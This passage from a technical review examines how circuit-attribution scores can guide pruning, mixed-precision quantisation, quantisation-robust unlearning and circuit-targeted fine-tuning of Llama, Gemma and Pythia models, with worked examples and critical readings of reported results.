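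In an MLP sublayer, those rows and columns belong to hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one that reads from the residual stream and one that writes back to it. Llama models have a second reading vector, and they multiply its output by the output of the first. In Llama-3.2-3B, the residual stream is 3,072 numbers wide, so deleting a hidden neuron removes 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 weights. Deleting 30 per cent of all hidden neurons removes about 630 million weights, a fifth of the model.

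A neuron-level score applies to a single neuron, which a pruning program can delete. A component-level score for an MLP sublayer only helps to decide whether to delete all 8,192 of its neurons or none. Head channels, read before the output matrix, also correspond to rows and columns of the weight matrices, although several heads may share the same value vectors.

CircuitKIT's pruning function first masks the low-scoring parts by setting them to zero. Masking doesn't make the model smaller or faster, but it shows how deletion would affect the answers, because a neuron whose activation is always zero adds nothing to the residual stream. A separate export step then removes the masked channels and saves a smaller model. Seth and colleagues report accuracy and perplexity after pruning, but no speeds or memory savings.

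The library can also pass its scores to LLM-Pruner, which can only delete whole heads. If a head's score is the sum of its channels' signed scores, it equals the head's component-level score, so scoring the channels separately doesn't help. Any benefit of finer scores must then come from the MLP sublayers, which hold three quarters of the weights in the layers of Llama-3.2-3B.

### Pruning for size and pruning to find a circuit

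ACDC and Edge Pruning also "prune", but they leave the model at its original size. The parts they remove usually still supply activations from the corrupt run. In that case, removing a unit that does the same thing on both prompts has little effect, even though deleting it from the model could change the output.

Suppose a unit outputs 5 on both the clean and corrupt prompts, and the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output is 0.4. Its attribution score is (5 − 5) × 0.4 = 0, which puts it at the bottom of the circuit ranking, and patching it changes nothing. But deleting it lowers its output from 5 to 0, which reduces the logit difference by an estimated 2.

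Researchers who prune a model to find a circuit want the model's own mechanism for one task and can ignore its other abilities. Those who prune to compress a model don't mind which mechanism survives, but they usually want the model to remain useful for more than one task.

### Magnitude, Taylor and Wanda scores

Three established pruning scores serve as comparisons:

- Magnitude is the size of a unit's weights, for example their average absolute value. It needs no data.
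- Wanda multiplies the absolute value of each weight by the typical size of the input that the weight receives.
- Taylor multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero.

Take a row with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4. Its magnitude score is 1.5 and its Wanda score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The row's output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the gradient at the output is 0.5, the gradients of the two weights are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the Taylor score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1. This equals the output times its gradient, 2 × 0.5. In general, for a row i with weights Wᵢⱼ, inputs xⱼ, output yᵢ and output gradient gᵢ,

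Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · ∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ gᵢ = yᵢ gᵢ

The Taylor score of a row is attribution patching with zero in place of the corrupt activation, provided the program keeps the signs of the terms while summing them. For the unit that always outputs 5, the Taylor score gives the correct estimate of 2. Michel and colleagues used almost the same score to remove heads in 2019. Taylor and EAP are both gradient methods, but Taylor estimates the effect of removing a unit, while EAP estimates the effect of changing the prompt.

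Wanda was designed for individual weights. Eswar and colleagues adapted it to rows by adding up the scores of each row's weights. Poor results from this version are weak evidence about how well Wanda works on individual weights.

### CircuitKIT's trial on BoolQ

BoolQ is a set of yes–no questions about short passages. Seth and colleagues computed scores from 128 examples, masked 30 per cent of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and measured accuracy on other questions. Retention is the accuracy after pruning divided by the original accuracy of 75.5 per cent. The accuracies in this table were calculated from the reported retention figures, and the perplexities were measured on Wikipedia text.

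| Selector | Retention (%) | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 100 | 75.5 | 11.05 |
| Taylor | 102.7 | 77.5 | 93.6 |
| IBCircuit | 98.6 | 74.4 | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7 | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6 | 65.4 | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1 | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9 | 39.2 | about 340,000 |
| Contextual decomposition | 50.2 | 37.9 | 1,406.6 |
| Magnitude | 50.1 | 37.8 | 3,335.1 |
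| Wanda | 50.1 | 37.8 | about 13,000 |

Pruning with IBCircuit, which trains its masks, or with two of the gradient methods preserved far more accuracy than pruning with magnitude or Wanda. But Taylor, an established pruning score, did best, so the trial gives no evidence that circuit scores improve on it. EAP-IG did badly, although Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default for discovery.

All the pruned models became much worse at predicting ordinary text. The IBCircuit model kept nearly all of its BoolQ accuracy, but its perplexity rose to 14 times the original, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the next token fell to a fourteenth. Among the five selectors at the top of the table, those with higher accuracy mostly had worse perplexity. CircuitKIT includes a module for retraining a pruned model's important parts, but Seth and colleagues report no results for it.

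### How much accuracy a broken model keeps

Pruning by magnitude and by Wanda left the model with the same accuracy, 37.8 per cent, although the resulting perplexities differ by a factor of four. Pruning by contextual decomposition gave an accuracy within 0.1 points of that. The most likely explanation is that all three pruned models chose the same one of the two possible answers for almost every question. If so, the other answer is correct for about 62 per cent of the questions.

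Assuming that "yes" is the more common answer, a model that doesn't use the passage would have a retention of 62.2 / 75.5 = 82 per cent if it always answered "yes" and 37.8 / 75.5 = 50 per cent if it always answered "no".

The BoolQ results of Eswar and colleagues fit this explanation. Many of their badly damaged models scored exactly 37.0 per cent, and several others scored between 62 and 63.6. When they zeroed a random 30 per cent of the rows of Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose from 10.6 to 762,286, but the model still scored 62.0 per cent on BoolQ, which is 75 per cent of the unpruned model's score. When they combined the rankings from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients, BoolQ accuracy was 39.2 per cent with 20 per cent of the rows removed and 63.2 per cent with 30 per cent removed. The extra damage probably moved the model's answers from "no" towards "yes" and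 is unlikely to have improved its reading.

A fairer scale would give 0 to a model that always answers "yes" and 100 to the unpruned model:

(accuracy − 62.2) / (75.5 − 62.2)

On this scale, Taylor scores 115 per cent, IBCircuit 92, EAP-GP 59 and EAP 24. All the others score below zero. Although EAP's retention is 86.6 per cent, the model is only about three points better than one that always answers "yes".

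EAP-IG's low accuracy could also understate what its pruned model can do. Suppose that the answer to 62 out of 100 questions is "yes", and that a pruned model says "yes" to only 8 questions but is right each time. It gets those 8 and all 38 "no" questions right, for a total of 46. Always answering "yes" would get 62 right, even though the pruned model can still tell some of the questions apart. A bias toward "no" like this would fit with EAP-IG having low accuracy but the lowest perplexity of any pruned model. Measuring accuracy separately on the "yes" and "no" questions would show whether the model had lost the ability to tell them apart or had only become biased toward one answer.

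How a program reads the answers also affects retention. *AuditKIT* (2026) tested versions of Llama-3.2-3B from which a third party had pruned MLP neurons. It used 100 BoolQ questions and counted an answer only if the text began with "yes" or "no". The version with 20 per cent pruning had a retention of 41 per cent, and retention did not fall steadily with heavier pruning. *AuditKIT* warns that the unpruned model may have been near chance, in which case the ratios are weak evidence of the effect of pruning.

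### Does a faithful circuit make a good pruning guide?

Seth and colleagues also compared each selector's retention with the faithfulness of its circuit under patching, which they measured on 300 separate examples. Across ten selectors, one more than they list in their results, the rank correlation was −0.78 (p = 0.010), so selectors with more faithful circuits tended to be worse guides to pruning.

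These results do not show that faithfulness does harm. Magnitude and Wanda were among the selectors with high faithfulness, although magnitude scores use no information about BoolQ. If such a ranking can pass the patching test when it keeps 70 per cent of the units, the test is too easy to distinguish good circuits from bad ones. Patching also replaces the removed units' activations with those from the corrupt prompt, whereas pruning eliminates them.

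The problem with BoolQ also affects the correlation. If the magnitude model had defaulted to "yes" instead of "no", its retention would have been about 82 per cent, and it would have moved from last place to fifth, just behind EAP. This would have changed the correlation even though the model was no better. The p-value is also doubtful because its calculation assumes that the ten selectors are independent, but EAP, EAP-GP and EAP-IG are variants of one formula.

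Faithfulness under zeroing should predict retention better, because zeroing the low-scoring units is nearly the same as pruning them. Seth and colleagues do not report how well it did so in this trial, only that it hardly agreed with faithfulness under patching (a correlation of −0.22).

All these figures come from one random seed. At component level, circuits from different samples can differ on about a quarter of the units to remove, so selectors with similar results could have ranked differently in a second run.

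The trial is part of a larger study by the same team, *Faithfulness Is Not Actionability* (2026), which was still under review when they described it. The study applies ten selectors to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-IT on two tasks, and also covers quantisation and fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues write that the results replicate "qualitatively" on the second model and the second task, but that the correlation between faithfulness and retention changes sign across tasks. These statements can both be true if the replicated finding is that patching faithfulness is an unreliable predictor of retention. The results do not support a general rule that more faithful circuits prune worse.

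### Which level did the trial use?

The paper gives two different accounts of what the trial removed. Its section on pruning describes how neuron-level scores go into LLM-Pruner and refers to this trial for the comparison with magnitude and Taylor. Its appendix instead describes masking "30% of attention heads and MLP blocks" and doesn't mention the level of the scores. The paper's sample configuration for the same model, task and sparsity uses neuron-level scores, but the trial may not have used that configuration.

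Two selectors that remove the same share of components could produce models of very different sizes. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP sublayers, so 30 per cent of its components is 210. One MLP sublayer contains 75.5 million weights, about 96 times as many as a head's own query and output weights. Removing 210 heads would delete about 6 per cent of the weights in the layers, while removing 200 heads and 10 MLP sublayers would delete about 32 per cent.

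Scoring whole components might also explain the odd result for EAP-IG. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG tends to rank MLP sublayers above heads, and their addition circuit for Llama-3.2-3B contained all 28 MLP sublayers. If EAP-IG also favored MLP sublayers on BoolQ, and the trial ranked all components together, pruning would have removed mostly heads. This could leave the model fairly fluent but unable to find the answer in the passage. This explanation is speculative, but a list of the removed components would be enough to check it.

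None of the pruning experiments by Seth and colleagues directly compares component-level with neuron-level scores. A fair comparison would use one attribution method, remove the same number of weights with each type of score, and repeat both runs with several samples. Until someone does this, the argument for using neuron-level scores in pruning is based on their fit with the matrices rather than on a measured advantage.

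### Evidence from removing single rows

The closest evidence on fine-grained pruning comes from row-removal experiments by Eswar and colleagues, who measured average accuracy on eight tasks, including BoolQ, as well as perplexity. They cite a 2025 proposal by Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues to use relevance propagation for pruning and circuit discovery in small language models.

| Model and selector | Unpruned (%) | 10% of rows removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
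|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients | 61.4 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, combined ranking | 61.4 | 32.2 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wanda | 61.4 | 27.7 | 28.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients | 67.1 | 58.4 | 48.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, combined ranking | 67.1 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 67.1 | 27.8 | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B, integrated gradients | 69.2 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 46.2 |
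| Gemma-3-12B, combined ranking | 69.2 | 64.5 | 58.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Wanda | 69.2 | 69.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |

Models that have collapsed score about 28 to 30 per cent on this average, so attribution usually preserves much more than Wanda does. The average covers eight tasks, so a default answer affects it less than it affects BoolQ alone. But the losses are still large, and removing just 10 per cent of the rows lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by about nine points with either attribution ranking.

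The best selector also depends on how many rows are removed. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10 per cent of rows that Wanda ranked lowest did not reduce accuracy or raise perplexity, while using either attribution ranking lowered accuracy by at least four points. At 20 per cent, the model pruned with Wanda collapsed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the combined ranking gave a perplexity of 257 with 10 per cent of the rows removed, 75 with 25 per cent and 120 with 30 per cent, so removing more rows sometimes reversed part of the rise in perplexity. A trial at a single sparsity, like the one on BoolQ, can therefore rank the selectors misleadingly.

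Removing 30 per cent of the rows is also harsher than removing 30 per cent of the neurons. A hidden neuron in these Llama models multiplies the outputs of two rows, so zeroing either row sets the neuron's output to zero. If the rows are chosen at random, a neuron keeps both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 51 per cent of the hidden neurons are lost. In Llama-3.2-3B, 22 per cent of the rows instead write to the residual stream, whose coordinates must be kept. The accuracy figures therefore can't be used to predict how well LLM-Pruner would do with the same scores.

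Eswar and colleagues got their lowest perplexity by removing only rows that ranked in the bottom 30 per cent under both LRP and integrated gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 10.6 for the intact model and 66 for the combined ranking. The rule removes fewer rows than either ranking alone unless the researchers used a higher cutoff to compensate, so part of the improvement probably comes from pruning less.

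## Choosing what to protect in quantisation

Unlike pruning, which deletes the parts of a model that matter least, quantisation keeps every part but stores its weights with fewer bits. Importance scores can help to choose the few weights to keep at higher precision. PAHQ, by contrast, rounds most of the model only during the circuit search.

### How rounding works

A model normally stores each weight in 16 bits. The 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B therefore take up about 16 GB, but would take up only 2 GB at 2 bits each. With N bits, a weight can have only 2^N different values. The standard method treats each row of a weight matrix separately and spaces these values evenly:

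step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^N − 1)

It shifts the values slightly so that one of them is exactly zero, then moves every weight to the nearest one. Here is a row of four weights at three levels of precision:

| Original weight | 4 bits (step 0.10) | 3 bits (step 0.21) | 2 bits (step 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.07 | −1.00 |
| −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.21 | −0.50 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
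| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The largest possible error is half a step, so it slightly more than doubles with each bit removed. At 2 bits, −0.27 nearly doubles in size and 0.12 becomes 0.

GPTQ, a widely used quantisation method, rounds a weight matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded so that the layer's output on a set of sample texts (the calibration data) changes as little as possible.

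Mixed-precision quantisation leaves some weights at 16 bits. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (Xiao, Sung and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which leaving just 1 per cent of the weights unrounded substantially improved accuracy.

### Why scattered weights cost more to protect

A program that protects scattered weights must also record where each one is. Xiao and colleagues count 32 bits for each protected weight, which leaves 16 for its position. If a share r of the weights stays precise, the average number of bits per weight is

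N(1 − r) + 32r

For r = 0.35 per cent and N = 2, this gives an average of 2.1 bits per weight. Protecting 30 per cent of the weights this way would take 11 bits per weight. If they formed complete rows or matrices, the program would not have to store each weight's position, and the average would be 6.2 bits.

Keeping scattered weights in a different format can also slow the model down. Graphics processors work fastest on large blocks of numbers in the same format, so the scattered weights need special code.

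How a score can guide quantisation depends on whether it applies to a component, a neuron or a single weight. A component's score can set the precision of all its matrices. A hidden neuron's score can protect the rows and columns that belong to that neuron. Scores for single weights are practical only if very few weights are protected.

Activation size was an early guide to what needs protection. In 2023, Lin, Tang and colleagues introduced Activation-aware Weight Quantization (AWQ) after finding that a small share of channels matters most and that these channels can be identified by their large activations. A channel here is any coordinate of the vector that enters a weight matrix, and it corresponds to one column of that matrix. The input multiplies any error in the weight, so rounding a weight of 0.12 to zero changes the row's output by 1.2 if the input is 10, but by only 0.012 if the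 input is 0.1.

AWQ protects the important columns by multiplying their weights by a constant before rounding and dividing the corresponding inputs by the same constant. All weights keep the same format, so no columns need to be stored at 16 bits. With a constant of 4, the weight of 0.12 becomes 0.48, which rounds to 0.5 at 2 bits, and the input of 10 becomes 2.5. The product is 1.25, close to the correct 1.2. This works only for a few columns, because scaling up many of them would widen the range of each row and therefore increase the rounding step.

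### Scoring single weights for a task

A large activation does not always affect the answer. Task-Circuit Quantization (TaCQ) therefore estimates how much rounding each weight would harm a particular task. Xiao and colleagues adapt attribution patching for this purpose. Instead of two prompts, they compare two versions of the model on the same prompt, one with its original weights and one with every weight rounded. If Q(W) is the rounded value of a weight W, the estimated change in the loss L is

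L(Q(W)) − L(W) ≈ (Q(W) − W) · ∂L/∂W

TaCQ takes absolute values and also multiplies by the size of the weight:

score = |W| · |∂L/∂W| · |Q(W) − W|

Suppose the gradients for the four weights in the table have sizes 3, 1, 4 and 2. At 2 bits, the weights change by 0, 0.23, 0.12 and 0, so change times gradient gives 0, 0.23, 0.48 and 0. Multiplying these by the weights' sizes gives the full scores, which are 0, 0.062, 0.058 and 0. Ranking by change times gradient would protect the weight of 0.12, while ranking by the full score would protect the weight of −0.27.

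The complete procedure has four steps:

1. Round all the weights with GPTQ and record how far each one moves.
2. Run the original model on examples of the task, compute the gradients, and average the scores over the examples.
3. Set aside the highest-scoring weights, usually about 0.35 per cent, at 16 bits.
4. Round the remaining weights with GPTQ.

Xiao and colleagues include the weight's size because, without it, a weight close to an available value scores almost zero even if its gradient is large. The recorded change is only an estimate, since setting some weights aside alters how GPTQ quantises the others. But multiplying by the weight's size cannot solve the problem of near-zero scores. In the example, −1.00 has a steep gradient but still scores zero because its recorded change is zero.

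Their comparison of scores on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many academic subjects, gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in per cent:

| Score used to choose the protected weights | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 33.0 | 59.8 |
| Gradient, with signs | 34.2 | 61.7 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| Gradient × weight size | 47.9 | 63.3 |
| Gradient × change from rounding | 47.8 | 63.2 |
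| All three factors | 49.2 | 63.9 |

Signed gradients do badly because they cancel across examples, much as signed attribution scores do. Gradient times weight size is the unsigned Taylor pruning score for a single weight. It uses no information about rounding, yet it comes within 1.3 points of the full score at 2 bits. The full score's small advantage at 3 bits may be noise, since the same method reached only 63.3 per cent in the main experiment.

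### Results at 2 and 3 bits

Xiao and colleagues compared TaCQ with plain GPTQ and three mixed-precision methods, using the same calibration data for all of them. SqueezeLLM protects scattered weights, most chosen by size and a few by squared gradient. SPQR also protects scattered weights but chooses them by how much they affect the output of their own layer. SliM-LLM gives some groups of columns one bit more than the target and others one bit fewer.

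The tests were MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Spider (turning questions into database queries). The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three runs for MMLU and GSM8K:

| Method | GSM8K, 2 bits | MMLU, 2 bits | Spider, 2 bits | GSM8K, 3 bits | MMLU, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unquantised model | 73.5 | 66.5 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| GPTQ | 2.9 | 26.8 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 56.3 |
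| SqueezeLLM | 2.1 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| SPQR | 1.2 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| SliM-LLM | 20.1 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 62.0 |
| TaCQ | 36.1 | 49.2 | 21.9 | 67.1 | 63.3 |

TaCQ's lead is large at 2 bits. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent, TaCQ kept 58 per cent of the model's margin over guessing and SliM-LLM kept 24 per cent. At 3 bits, they kept 92 and 89 per cent, and the difference between them on GSM8K is smaller than the variation between runs. The 2-bit comparison may put SPQR at a disadvantage, because it had to round most weights to a single bit to meet the budget.

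The calibration data can matter as much as the score. Calibrating GPTQ on mathematics problems instead of web text raised a 3-bit model's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.5 to 52.0 per cent. At 4 bits, the same change added only about two points. On the humanities questions in MMLU, a 2-bit model quantised with TaCQ scored 48.0 per cent when calibrated on similar questions, 37.6 when calibrated on science questions and 31.2 when calibrated on Wikipedia text.

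The method also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 72.5 per cent on MMLU at 2.1 bits, compared with 62.5 per cent with SliM-LLM and 82.5 per cent before quantisation. The unquantised 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored slightly higher, at 73.9 per cent, but it takes up about 14 GB of memory, compared with 8.4 GB for the quantised 32-billion-parameter model.

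These results are good evidence that gradients can identify weights worth protecting, but they provide little evidence about circuits in the usual sense. Xiao and colleagues use "circuit" for any set of weights associated with performance on a task. They do not look for connections between components or test whether the protected weights can perform the task alone. They also do not compare scoring single weights with scoring whole neurons or components, so the experiment cannot show how much scoring at the level of single weights contributes.

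### Protecting whole components in CircuitKIT

Seth and colleagues tested scores from circuit discovery. They stored weights in 3 bits and activations in 8, and left 5 per cent in floating point, the original format. They used nine selectors, each with the same budget, to choose which components to protect, and measured retention, the share of accuracy that remained.

Across the nine selectors, retention had a rank correlation of +0.23 with faithfulness under patching (p = 0.55) and +0.73 with faithfulness under ablation (p = 0.031). In the pruning trial, however, the correlation with patching faithfulness was strongly negative.

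Seth and colleagues argue that ablation, which sets activations to zero, resembles rounding error more closely than patching does. This is partly right, because zeroing and rounding can both change an output that is the same on both prompts, while patching leaves it unchanged. In the earlier example, the unit that always outputs 5 might output 4.7 or 5.2 after rounding.

Zeroing a component removes its whole output, whereas rounding usually shifts the output slightly in either direction. Adding random noise about as large as the rounding error would imitate rounding more closely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists noise as one of the standard options for ablation.

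Seth and colleagues give a second explanation that fits poorly with their first. They argue that patching faithfulness fails to predict retention because quantisation doesn't force a choice between keeping and discarding components, so ranking errors do little harm. But if the ranking hardly matters, ablation faithfulness should not predict retention either. Their recipe also does divide the model's components into two groups, protected and rounded.

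Nine points are too few to decide between these explanations. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.73 and −0.5 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.23. The intervals overlap so much that ablation faithfulness may not be the better predictor. Correcting for the two tests would raise the p-value from 0.031 to 0.062. As in the pruning trial, the selectors are not fully independent.

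The correlations also don't show how much the choice of selector matters. The ranks could correlate at 0.73 even if all nine selectors kept between 95 and 96 per cent of the accuracy. Seth and colleagues report no retention figures for individual selectors or for a model with uniform precision. They conclude that circuit-guided protection did not do significantly worse than uniform precision, which is a weak result for a method meant to do better.

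The data behind the averages are also unclear. The appendix describes a grid of nine selectors on two models with 45 results in total, or five per selector, which cannot be divided equally between two models.

The trial does not test neuron-level scoring, because the library combines all scores within a component before setting that component's precision. Every neuron in an MLP sublayer therefore gets the same number of bits, whatever its score.

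The budget may also have allowed each selector to choose only a few components. By default, the library ranks attention and MLP components separately, and Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP sublayers. If the 5 per cent budget applies to each component type, each selector could protect only one or two MLP sublayers.

### Unlearning that survives quantisation

Quantisation can also undo deliberate changes to a model. Machine unlearning retrains a model so it can no longer answer certain questions, such as those about biological weapons. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use circuit attribution to make this change last when someone later rounds the weights to 4 bits. They work at the company that develops CircuitKIT.

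Ordinary unlearning spreads its changes over all 8 billion weights of a model like Llama-3.1-8B. Sadhu and colleagues estimate that each weight can then move by only about 0.000002 without harming the model's other abilities. The smallest step in their 4-bit format is about 0.00084, so quantisation rounds most weights to the same value they would have had before unlearning, and the knowledge can return.

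Their method, MANSU, concentrates the changes in three stages:

1. EAP-IG compares prompts with right and wrong answers and ranks whole MLP sublayers. The highest-ranked ones form the circuit.
2. Training raises the loss on the unwanted answers but changes only these sublayers. It leaves out the 1 per cent of their weights that matter most for other questions, and a penalty keeps the model's other predictions close to the original.
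3. Any weight that has moved by less than a rounding step moves a full step in the same direction.

The main test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in per cent, and guessing would score 25. NPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability than a frozen copy of the original does.

| Method | Biology, before rounding | Biology, after rounding | MMLU |
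|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3 | not reported | 60.3 |
| Raising the loss with all weights | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| NPO | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| MANSU | 43.0 | 39.0 | 57.3 |

MANSU's forgetting survived quantisation, as accuracy on the unwanted questions did not rise after rounding in any of eight combinations of model and dataset. But its advantage over NPO is small here. Sadhu and colleagues write that NPO achieved half as much forgetting, although their figures show reductions of 32.0 points for NPO and 33.3 for MANSU. MANSU also forgot less in some other tests. On Qwen-3-8B, accuracy on the biology questions fell only from 80.3 to 61.7 per cent before rounding and to 58.1 after it.

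Sadhu and colleagues take the further drop after rounding as a sign that quantisation strengthens the forgetting, but rounding could also lower the original model's accuracy, which they did not test.

Choosing the sublayers by attribution worked better than choosing the same number at random, though only one random set was tested. Accuracy on the biology questions was 43.0 per cent with attribution and 50.0 per cent with the random set, while MMLU accuracy was 57.3 per cent with attribution and 47.0 per cent with the random set. The forgetting also survived rounding with the random set, where accuracy fell by another 2.4 points, so attribution mainly helped the model forget more of the biology and keep more of its other knowledge. Even without the third stage, accuracy fell slightly after rounding instead of recovering.

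It is also unclear exactly which method produced these results. Sadhu and colleagues variously describe the circuit as ten, five or three sublayers. They say the ten-sublayer version covers about 3.2 per cent of the model's weights, but ten MLP sublayers in Llama-3.1-8B hold about 22 per cent. According to the main text, the last stage enlarges weight changes that are too small to survive rounding, but according to one passage in the appendix, it resets those weights to their original values.

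## Fine-tuning only the units a circuit selects

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. It normally changes all the weights, which can damage abilities that the examples don't use. Training only the units in the task's circuit might limit this damage, and might also improve the result if those are the units that need to change.

### From a score to a training rule

A gradient mask freezes the weights of unselected units. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, η the learning rate, and M a matrix with 1 for every selected weight and 0 for the rest. Each training step computes

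W_new = W − η (M ⊙ G)

where ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. Suppose W has the rows (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3), the gradients are (2, 1) and (4, −3), and η is 0.1. If the mask selects only the first row, it becomes (0.3, −0.3) and the second row keeps its values, although its gradients are larger. The program must also switch off weight decay for the frozen weights, since weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, whatever its gradient.

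A mask can use scores to select either individual neurons or whole components. In Llama-3.2-3B, selecting one hidden neuron makes its 9,216 weights trainable, while selecting a head or an MLP sublayer makes all of that component's weights trainable.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W completely, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to W:

W_new = W + (α / r) BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A query matrix in Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 × 3,072 weights, or 9.4 million. At rank 16, its adapter has 2 × 16 × 3,072 = 98,304 trainable weights, about 1 per cent as many.

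The product BA generally changes every row and column of W, so an ordinary adapter cannot target a single neuron. LoRA therefore requires component-level scores, and any neuron-level scores must first be combined. Scores for individual heads are also too fine, because the query matrix contains the weights of all 24 heads in a layer and the adapter applies to the whole matrix. Holding some rows of B at zero would avoid this limitation by leaving the same rows of W unchanged, but none of the experiments below does so.

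CircuitKIT supports both methods. Its fine-tuning function finds the weights of the highest-scoring heads and MLP sublayers, and the user then builds a mask from them or chooses which matrices to adapt with LoRA.

### Tracing circuits during fine-tuning

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked circuits as models learned mathematical tasks that they initially did badly. Their main model was the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B. The tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples, and evaluating linear functions.

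They ran EAP-IG on the original model and at ten checkpoints during LoRA training, keeping 5 per cent of the edges each time. The circuits were faithful throughout, even before training, when the model correctly answered only 18 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems up to 300. A faithful circuit at that stage mostly reproduces wrong answers, so it need not contain a working method for arithmetic.

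The researchers measured change by counting the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints and dividing each count by the number in the first circuit. By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The changes shrank as training went on, and most of the added and removed edges were in the middle layers. Full fine-tuning, two other methods that train few parameters, and two larger models gave similar results.

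The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components. This may be true, but the measure is biased towards showing more change in edges than in nodes. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so training could replace nine of a node's ten edges without changing the node count.

They then used the edge changes to improve LoRA. Their method, CircuitLoRA, compares the circuits before and after an initial fine-tuning run and picks the five layers with the most edge changes. It then starts again from the original model with a higher rank in those layers. The other layers also get adapters, so the circuit decides where to put extra capacity and does not freeze any layer's adapters. A control, RandomLoRA, gives the extra rank to five random layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

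| Method | Trainable share (%) | Add/subtract to 300 | Multiply/divide | Sequences | Common multiples | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 18.3 | 39.75 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| RandomLoRA, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72 | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
| CircuitLoRA, ranks 8 and 32 | 0.72 | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |
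| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75 | 80.5 | 96.25 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 79.2 | 95.75 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 100.0 |

On average across these five tests and four other number ranges for addition and subtraction, CircuitLoRA beat rank-16 LoRA by 2.5 points and RandomLoRA, the random control, by 4.0. It performed about as well as rank-32 LoRA with less than half the trainable parameters. This is the best evidence so far that circuit information can improve fine-tuning.

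Differences in learning rates make the comparison less clear. CircuitLoRA used a separate rate for the five chosen layers, which varied by task from 0.00006 to 0.0006, while ordinary LoRA mostly used 0.0003. On sequences, where CircuitLoRA had its largest lead, the chosen layers trained at twice the normal rate. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not say whether RandomLoRA's five layers used the same rates. They also used the same fifth of the data to find the circuits and to test accuracy, and they mention no separate data for choosing learning rates.

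The paper describes each accuracy as the mean of five runs, but the figures for multiplication and division look like results from single runs. Every one of them is a multiple of 0.25, the step size for a single run on 400 questions. Means of five runs could fall on any multiple of 0.05.

A larger version of CircuitLoRA, described as using ranks 32 and 64, did slightly better still. Its reported share of trainable parameters, 1.42 per cent, is too low for those ranks, since rank 32 in every layer would already make 1.75 per cent of parameters trainable. The reported share is consistent with ranks 16 and 64.

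The initial fine-tuning run cancels much of the saving from a small adapter. The researchers tried to avoid that run for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 by combining circuits they had already found for the separate operations. Choosing layers this way gave 65.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 for the two-step task's own circuit, 62.3 for random layers and 61.1 for rank-16 LoRA.

### A random mask on BoolQ

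If training 30 per cent of a model's weights works better than training all of them, the benefit could come from the choice of weights or simply from changing fewer of them. A random mask of equal size trains the same number of weights without using any information about the circuit, so the difference in performance between the circuit mask and the random mask measures what the circuit adds.

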